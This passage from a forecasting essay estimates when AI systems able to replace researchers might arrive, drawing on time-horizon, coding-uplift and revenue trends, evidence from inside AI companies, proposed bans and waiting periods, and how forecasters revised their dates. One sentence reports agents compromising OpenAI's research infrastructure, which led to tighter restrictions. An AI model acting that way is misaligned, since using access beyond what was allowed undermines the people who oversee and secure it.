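Lifland and colleagues now prefer a measure called coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. They subtract 1, so no speed-up counts as zero, and assume the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

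If each of those doublings also had a 5% chance of being the last, the chance of getting there would be about 80%. This is close to the 75% from the horizon example only by coincidence, because a doubling of uplift and a doubling of horizon aren't the same amount of progress. The result also depends on today's uplift, which is uncertain. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. The chance is 71% if today's uplift is 1.2, which leaves 6.6 doublings, and 87% if it is 4, which leaves 2.7.

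Forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which surprised the three forecasters and slightly reassured them. The agreement supports their estimate of when an Automated Coder would arrive more than it supports the claim that one will arrive at all, because each method extends a rising trend to some threshold, and all three trends could stop for the same reason.

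### Abilities that the tests leave out

A harder problem for the ceiling argument is that an APS system may need abilities that aren't on the measured scale. Suppose the premise requires good judgement as well as a 2,000-hour horizon, and that AI has an independent 70% chance of ever reaching the required judgement. The 57% from the first example becomes 40%, and the 75% becomes 52%. Gains on the horizon scale can't raise the total above 70%, even if models reach 2,000 hours.

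The assumption of independence matters a great deal here, because if the methods that lengthen time horizons also improve judgement, a longer horizon should raise the 70% chance for judgement. The rise in METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations suggests some connection. A forecaster who responded by raising that chance from 70% to 85% would raise the total from 52% to 64%. But METR's ratings come from a single kind of task, and models still did poorly on it.

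Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the study in which AI agents wrote two rejected research papers, is more sceptical. Newsroom America reports that, commenting on METR's November 2026 update, he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would need much more work. His comments are more a reason to be unsure about the 70% than to lower it.

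Many AI researchers have doubted that existing methods can supply the missing abilities. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches with more computing power and data was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, the 24 researchers on the report's panel found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, and lacked humanlike memory for particular events.

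The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. University researchers may be less attached to the companies' methods, but they see less of the companies' unreleased work. Many respondents favoured a different approach from the companies'. About 62% of those who answered a question on human-level reasoning thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the methods needed.

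The 76% is weaker evidence for "never" than it appears. It concerns current approaches, but premise 1 would also be true if someone built an APS system using an approach nobody has thought of yet. It also concerns AGI, a higher bar than Carlsmith's. A respondent could consistently believe that scaling will fail, that a new method will succeed in 2045, and that premise 1 is almost certainly true. That respondent's doubts about scaling would affect the date but barely change π.

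The survey is also old for this field. AAAI published it in March 2025, the month METR first reported time horizons. Since then, agents have translated half a million lines of code in 11 days and run their own experiments for six days, which at least weakens the complaint about long-term planning. Those projects provide less evidence about continuous learning. An agent can keep notes on what it has tried, but a person who spends six days on a problem also gets better at that kind of problem. If this difference matters, agents could do well on self-contained tests for years and still be unable to replace an experienced employee.

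Three quarters of AAAI's respondents also agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and 8% disagreed. Poor tests can hide progress as well as a ceiling on capabilities, so this result doesn't favour either side.

### How agents do on real research work

Researchers can check the tests against data from inside AI companies. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) examines the tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed.

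Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for several task lengths. However, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction during an afternoon's work can be very useful to a researcher and still fail an autonomy evaluation.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on where agents' performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a trained model.

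In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these reports and similar data from Google to argue that tests have misled forecasters. Naam compares models' 80% horizons. METR has no reliable measurements for the newest models, so Naam estimates their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

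| Estimated or forecast 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from ECI, for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Estimate from ECI, for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

*AI 2027* is an influential scenario by the leaders of the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes vastly more capable than people within a few years. The estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

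Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect. Evaluators need tasks they can mark mechanically as a success or failure, so they favour clear-cut problems over messy real work, even within computer science. According to Naam's figures, the gap is also growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

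OpenAI's agents can have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and still complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks if their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, which the curve METR uses allows. If those tasks typically take three hours, the two figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. The agents are unreliable even on short tasks but often succeed at much longer ones. For premise 1, the 50% horizon may matter more in work where an agent can try again after a failure, such as searching for a flaw in a computer system, while the 80% horizon matters more where a single mistake has serious consequences.

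### Three objections to Naam's comparison

Naam's addendum records three objections from critics. The first is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Nobody has tested the newest models on enough long tasks to check the conversion from ECI scores to horizons, and an index built mostly from short questions could be inaccurate for horizons as long as 26.7 hours. But only an enormous error would remove the gap. Even if the ECI estimates were five times too long, the corrected horizons would still be nearly seven times OpenAI's internal results for the same models.

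METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to each task, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would take to do its own researchers' everyday work. If that person already knows the code, a task that METR would count as two hours might count as half an hour at OpenAI. Some of the 33-fold gap may therefore reflect this difference in measurement rather than a difference between the agents.

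Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment irresponsible and urges the company to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether it is far ahead. If it is, Naam's figures show only that the other two companies are behind, and one company is enough to make premise 1 true.

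The last objection is that some tasks are impossible, which could matter more than it seems. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in someone else's system or an improvement from an idea that doesn't work. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's curve, that makes the measured 80% horizon 4 times shorter if β, the steepness of the curve, is 1, and 16 times shorter if β is 0.5. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

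So a modest share of impossible tasks could account for much of the 33-fold gap. It wouldn't explain why the gap is growing unless that share grew too. That could happen if researchers set more ambitious tasks, but Naam's critics would need data to show that it has.

### A delay or a ceiling?

Even if the whole gap is real, it could mean that agents at work will reach the same horizons later, or that they never will. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If workplace horizons double every 3.6 months, the latest rate on METR's tests, agents at work will remain about 18 months behind agents on tests. In that case, a forecaster who had relied on the tests should push every arrival date 18 months later and leave π unchanged.

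A growing gap more strongly suggests a ceiling, but it can also occur without one. The table shows three invented paths for a workplace horizon that starts at 12 minutes.

| How the workplace horizon grows | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 1.6 hours | 12.8 hours | 102 hours | After 4.4 years |
| Doubles once a year | 24 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.6 hours | After 13.3 years |
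| Doubles three times in the first year, then half as many times each year as the year before | 1.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 7.6 hours | Never |

After one year, the path that ends in a ceiling is identical to the fastest path, and the path whose horizon doubles once a year is far behind both. But the horizon that doubles once a year keeps growing, while the path with a ceiling levels off just below 13 hours. The size of the gap is therefore little help in identifying a ceiling. A path has a ceiling if each doubling takes longer than the one before, by enough that the horizon never reaches the target.

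Slow, steady growth would also meet Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. A workplace horizon that was 12 minutes in 2026 and doubled every year would pass 2,000 hours around 2040. If it doubled every three years, it would pass that mark in about 2066. Naam's evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI will replace researchers in 2027, but a much weaker reason to doubt Carlsmith's premise, unless growth is coming to a stop.

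Four months of data can't show whether agents are getting better at real work. If the length of task they can complete doubles every year, it grows by only 26% in four months, and changes in the work people give them could easily hide or exaggerate that growth. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. If people assign harder work as agents improve, success rates can stay flat while ability rises. Success rates could also rise without any gain in ability, because people learn which jobs agents are good at and stop giving them the rest. A fixed set of real workplace tasks, which each new model attempts without help, would avoid both problems.

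The growth rate measured on such a set would be more useful than the level, just as ErnestScribbler found METR's doubling time more reliable than its horizons. An unfamiliar code base or a constant share of impossible tasks can make every model's horizon too short by the same factor without changing the growth rate.

Premise 1 is about what people could build, so a delay doesn't affect it if companies are merely slow to give capable agents the access and information they need. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it brought the service back with tighter restrictions. From 7 August it also confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. Both dates fall within the months over which Naam found slow growth. If the restrictions kept researchers from using the best model freely, part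 of the slowdown was unrelated to the model's capabilities.

Agents have clearly improved at some work that benchmarks hardly cover. Staff at OpenAI say that agents are now excellent at finding faults in the company's research infrastructure, a messy job that depends on knowing how its systems fit together. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help have also fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to.

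Planning is the least settled case. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That small share doesn't prove that agents are bad at planning, because a plan takes fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to keep the decisions for themselves. The growth also doesn't show whether the plans are any good. To tell whether good planning is delayed or will never arrive, OpenAI would need to track how often its researchers adopt an agent's plan over one of their own, and how often the adopted plans work.

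## What could prevent arrival that test scores do not measure?

Progress could also stop for reasons unrelated to what AI systems can learn. Carlsmith predicts that highly capable agents will eventually be possible, barring "catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress." Autonomy evaluations measure none of these. Governments could halt the research, companies could run short of chips or electricity, or a war could destroy the factories and laboratories the work depends on.

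### What would a ban have to forbid?

Premise 1 is about what people could build, so a ban affects it only by changing what they know how to do or can afford. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes compulsory waiting periods and distinguishes between blocking a model's public release, its use inside the company that made it, and the training of later versions. A stricter law could also forbid the research.

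| Activity forbidden | What can continue | Effect on premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model to the public | Training, research and use inside the company | Small, mostly through lost revenue |
| Using a new model inside the company | Training, and research by people and older models | Delay |
| Training more capable models | Research on methods, chip design, small experiments | Delay, but the premise can come true during the ban |
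| Research towards more capable AI | Use of existing models | The premise stays false while the ban holds, if it starts early enough and covers every country |

annawang decided against blocking training, partly because a ban would create an "algorithmic overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody could use in a large training run, so the first run after the ban could bring an unusually big jump in ability. Under Carlsmith's wording, an APS system becomes possible once the methods are good enough and somebody could afford the chips, so the overhang matters even if the ban never ends. An autonomy evaluation couldn't confirm this, because there would be no model to test.

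"Possible" also needs a time limit, which Carlsmith doesn't give. Suppose a ban is still in force in 2070. Most people would probably call an APS system possible if engineers needed only permission and six months of training to build it, but it isn't possible if they need another ten years of research.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would forbid developing superintelligence as well as deploying it. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second half of this definition is close to the danger Carlsmith had in mind when he described APS systems.

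This ban would be permanent, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A separate pause on the most advanced AI systems would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies could then go back to building systems that fall just short of superintelligence, and might learn enough from them to know how to build it. Premise 1 would then be true even though everyone was obeying the law.

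Another part of the bill could take effect at a much lower level of ability. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A critic objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If so, this part would do the most to keep premise 1 false, because stopping work at today's level would leave much more undiscovered than stopping just before the threshold.

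The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by early December, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so they will decide which bills get a vote, but President Trump could still veto this one. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

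### How much delay has restraint bought?

AI companies have so far slowed themselves down only slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

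Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the training run can start later but use better methods.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", and he and Lifland could both be right. Amodei is comparing the delay with the gaps between competing American companies, which are rarely more than a few months. A company can give up much of its lead with little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

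Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effect of a waiting period on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect on superintelligence.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
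|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because every new model has to wait. But research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind. Lifland's figures for the longer period are also based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

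All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't independently confirm one another. The model can also be wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's November assessment implies. Still, the estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor to matter for 2070, because a five-month delay would lower forecaster B's 65% for that year by only about 0.3 percentage points.

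A much longer slowdown would require more than one country to take part. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a ban only in the United States would delay the point at which premise 1 becomes true by about the length of that lead, because the premise is true once anyone can build the system. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore commit the US government to seeking international agreements and to using tools such as export controls.

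### Chips, electricity and war

Companies can also slow down because they can't get enough chips or electricity. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres would roughly double their electricity use by 2030. Slow grid connections, or shortages of chips and power equipment, could keep companies from expanding that fast.

Local opposition also makes data centres harder to build. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that American voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data-centre development in the November elections. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

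Suppose, as in the earlier example, that computation and better algorithms each supply half of AI progress. Halving the growth of computation would then slow progress by a quarter and extend a ten-year wait to a little over thirteen years. The wait would be longer still if having less computation for experiments also slowed the search for better algorithms.

Shortages like these lower π only if an APS system needs more computation than people could ever supply. A long queue for grid connections would be weak evidence of that, and local restrictions may only lead companies to build data centres elsewhere. If electricity use does double by 2030, any shortages before then will have slowed growth without ending it.

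A major war could cause a longer delay by destroying the factories that make advanced chips. But published methods would survive, and governments at war might spend more on military AI. A catastrophe would prevent arrival for good only if it ended or permanently crippled the kind of society that can do this research.

### Alarming scores can make a halt more likely

A high test score can bring forward the date a forecaster expects if research continues, and also make governments more willing to stop the research. A forecaster can keep the two effects apart by estimating the probability of arrival with and without a halt. If h is the chance of a halt, the overall probability of arrival by year Y is:

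F(Y) = (1 − h) × F(Y, no halt) + h × F(Y, halt)

In this illustrative example, an alarming score raises the chance of a halt from 10% to 40%. A halt would last about ten years.

| Illustrative figures | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt | 10% | 40% |
| Arrival by 2030 without a halt | 40% | 60% |
| Arrival by 2030 with a halt | 5% | 10% |
| **Arrival by 2030 overall** | **36.5%** | **40%** |
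| Arrival by 2070 without a halt | 85% | 90% |
| Arrival by 2070 with a halt | 80% | 87% |
| **Arrival by 2070 overall** | **84.5%** | **88.8%** |

The score raises the 2030 forecast by 20 percentage points assuming no halt, but by only 3.5 points once the chance of a halt is included. If the score had raised the chance of a halt above 47%, it would have made arrival by 2030 less likely overall. The score can't lower the example's 2070 forecast, because that forecast would be 87% even if a halt were certain, which is still above its starting point.

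Events in November 2026 fit the first step of this feedback. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also predicted very rapid progress and called for a pause.

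But calling for a pause does not mean one will happen. The AI Futures Project had also been working on ways to slow AI down for months before it changed its forecast. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay. There is little evidence so far of how much test scores change what governments or companies do.

High scores could also lead a government to speed up AI development rather than halt it. Trump describes AI as a race with China and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this might respond to a high score by spending more and removing obstacles. The forecaster should then give a halt a lower probability and expect arrival even sooner.

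Restraint can also come too late. If governments wait for a frightening score before they act, companies may already know nearly everything they need to build an APS system. A halt can't make premise 1 false again once somebody can build one.

If no APS system arrives by 2035 because governments have forbidden the research, the delay is no evidence that such systems are impossible. Davidson's calculations would count those years as failures if they used calendar time, but not if they used the amount of research done.

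### How long would a halt have to last?

Two hypothetical forecasters at the start of 2027 both put π at 95% and use the same lognormal spread as A and B. One expects a median wait of 5 years and the other 25. All research worldwide then stops immediately, and later resumes from where it stopped at the same pace. The figures are again invented.

| Length of halt | 5-year wait: arrival by end of 2028 | 5-year wait: arrival by end of 2070 | 25-year wait: arrival by end of 2070 | Both: arrival at any date |
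|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 94% | 68% | 95% |
| 1 year | 5% | 94% | 67% | 95% |
| 3 years | 0% | 93% | 66% | 95% |
| 10 years | 0% | 92% | 59% | 95% |
| 30 years | 0% | 81% | 27% | 95% |
| Permanent | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A three-year halt rules out arrival by 2028 but takes only one or two percentage points off either forecaster's probability of arrival by 2070. A ten-year halt lowers the 2070 probability more for a forecaster who already expected a long wait, because more of that forecaster's possible arrival dates fall close to 2070.

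A halt that ended in 2071 would keep premise 1 false, as a permanent one would, but it would leave π at 95%. If a worldwide ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 41% chance of lasting until the end of 2070, which would greatly reduce the probability of premise 1. But it would have less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years. To lower π much, the ban would have to become harder to break over time.

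Some people who want a halt intend it to be temporary. Lifland wants to prevent people from developing existentially dangerous AI until they know with high confidence how to build it safely. If that plan succeeded, APS systems would still become possible, but later.

Because AI research could halt permanently, evidence about the speed of progress can also change π. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that a catastrophe or a law ends AI research forever. The chance of this happening before an APS system becomes possible is 12% if the wait is 25 years, but only 2.5% if it is 5 years. A test score that reduced the estimated wait from 25 years to 5 would therefore raise π by about nine percentage points, even if it gave no evidence about technical ceilings. But if the same score alarmed governments so much that the yearly chance of a permanent halt rose to 2.5%, the chance of a halt over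 those five years would be 12% again, and π would return to its original value.

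## How have forecasters changed their numbers?

Forecasters who publish an estimate and later revise it show how people use test scores in practice. The AI Futures Project publishes such revisions most regularly. In 2026 it changed its dates for two milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The later one is the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

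| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 | "Likely" during 2027 |

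The April revision came mostly from coding tests. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's new task suite and the results of recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change brings his forecast forward by about six months. Perhaps a third of his revision therefore came from a new guess about the required time horizon, which no test had measured.

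In August the three forecasters moved their medians by only a few months, although they had added coding uplift and company revenue to their methods. Lifland and colleagues also published the dates by which each of them put the chance of arrival at 10% and at 90%.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
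| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' 10% dates are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. They disagree mostly about how long the wait could be if something goes wrong. Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% probability by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

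The November revision followed METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because many futures in the first set had been growing faster than that. Most of the simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in the automation of Anthropic's research, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

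A forecaster who discards more than 24 of every 25 simulated futures is relying on the unusual ones that remain. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion. They all still think the Superhuman AI Researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Other people changed their minds after the same report. Mowshowitz writes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that there are many sceptics.

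### Where "never" went

The headline forecasts in these updates are dates, with no separate probability for "never". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project says it still believes that people will eventually build AGI and superintelligence. It treats their arrival as settled, though it considers the date highly uncertain.

The group built the same belief into its model. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve, and the forecasters choose where it levels off. Lifland and colleagues set that level above 100%, because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that people do better, which they consider unrealistic. The model can put full coding automation decades away but excludes the possibility that AI stops just short of it for good, so a test score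 fed into such a model can change only the predicted date.

Their personal forecasts are less strict, and a 90% date sets a minimum for π, the probability that the capability ever arrives. Lifland gave a 90% date for the Automated Coder, so he must have thought there was at least a 90% chance that one would arrive. The remaining 10% could be for arrival after 2070 or for "never".

Since August, the three forecasters have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns. Their earlier written explanations implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but they admit that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had assumed there would be none. A difference between a forecast from before August and a later one could therefore reflect a change in what they were forecasting as well as a change of mind.

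### Revisions towards later dates

In 2025 several of the same people had instead moved their dates later. At the start of that year, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these estimates to 15% and 45%, as he explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

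Greenblatt moved to later dates even though progress had sped up. METR's horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. But he had thought a much bigger acceleration was plausible, with models reaching an eight-hour horizon by August, and GPT-5 reached only about two and a quarter hours. Someone who had expected the historical pace to continue should have moved to earlier dates after seeing the same results.

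Although the results made Greenblatt expect a longer wait, he also took them as evidence that progress hadn't levelled off soon after GPT-4 and would continue at a fairly fast rate for longer, which made an early ceiling seem less likely to him. He saw a reasonable case for raising his 2033 figure, but thought the lack of unusually fast progress outweighed it. He published no figure for "never" or for any date after 2033.

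Greenblatt expected models' time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, but they have grown faster. At the rate he expected, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to between 15 and 24 hours by November 2026, depending on which of METR's suites is used for the starting point. In its November update, METR put recent models' horizons at about a working week.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2030 a year later. Lifland's moved from 2031 in April 2025 to the start of 2035. Some of this was a response to evidence, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of the group's change to improvements in its modelling. Under Lifland's central assumptions, the new model predicted a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, about five years later than the old model had.

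| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before coding is fully automatic | 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| The model now includes the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Correcting a bug or an unrealistic assumption is a good reason to change a forecast, but it doesn't show how test results affect forecasts. METR's 2026 assessment contradicts the largest item in the table most directly, because it found that AI was speeding up research far more than the new model predicted.

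The forecasters also influence one another. In August 2025, after a conversation with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo announced a median of late 2029 and recommended Greenblatt's analysis. A year later he used a longer doubling time for coding uplift than the data alone suggested to him, partly because he respected Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. Several forecasters moving in the same direction is therefore weaker confirmation than the same number of independent revisions would be.

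### Grading a scenario

Another way to update is to compare the pace of real events with a scenario's timeline. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February 2026 for *AI 2027*, which they co-wrote. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the scenario's 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

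At 65% of the pace, each stage of the scenario takes about one and a half times as long. The rise from full coding automation to superintelligence, which happens within 2027 in the scenario, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and when they adjusted for this, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

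As more data came in, the forecasters raised their estimate of progress to about 75% of the scenario's pace in July and to 70% to 90% in August. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method can change only the predicted timing, because progress at any pace above zero eventually reaches the end of the scenario. It can't detect a limit on capabilities until progress has almost stopped.

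Opinions outside this small group swung as well. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that making AI agents work would take another decade, but two months later he described them as "powerful alien tools" that were transforming his profession. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) notes that moods about AI have risen and fallen since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology. In late 2025, for example, many people saw GPT-5 as a failure although it was exactly on the existing trend. Wiblin also says that, as far as he could tell, the agents that changed people's minds arrived without progress on continual learning, which sceptics had called essential. This counts against the view that coding agents can't advance far without continual learning.

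### Who underestimated progress?

In early 2025, most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over the next 18 months. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

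| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
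| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, and the median answer was wrong by 28 years. Todd had given the result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The other 40% includes both later success and no success at all, so it doesn't show how much the experts doubted that AI would ever succeed.

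The other rows are weaker evidence than you might expect from how many there are. Todd traces many of his errors to one uncertainty, whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier average. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, so several of them failed together when the fast trend continued. All of these questions also cover only a year or two, so they are a fair test of how well people judge the pace of progress, but they can't show whether anyone's estimate for 2070 is accurate. Most forecasters did expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one.

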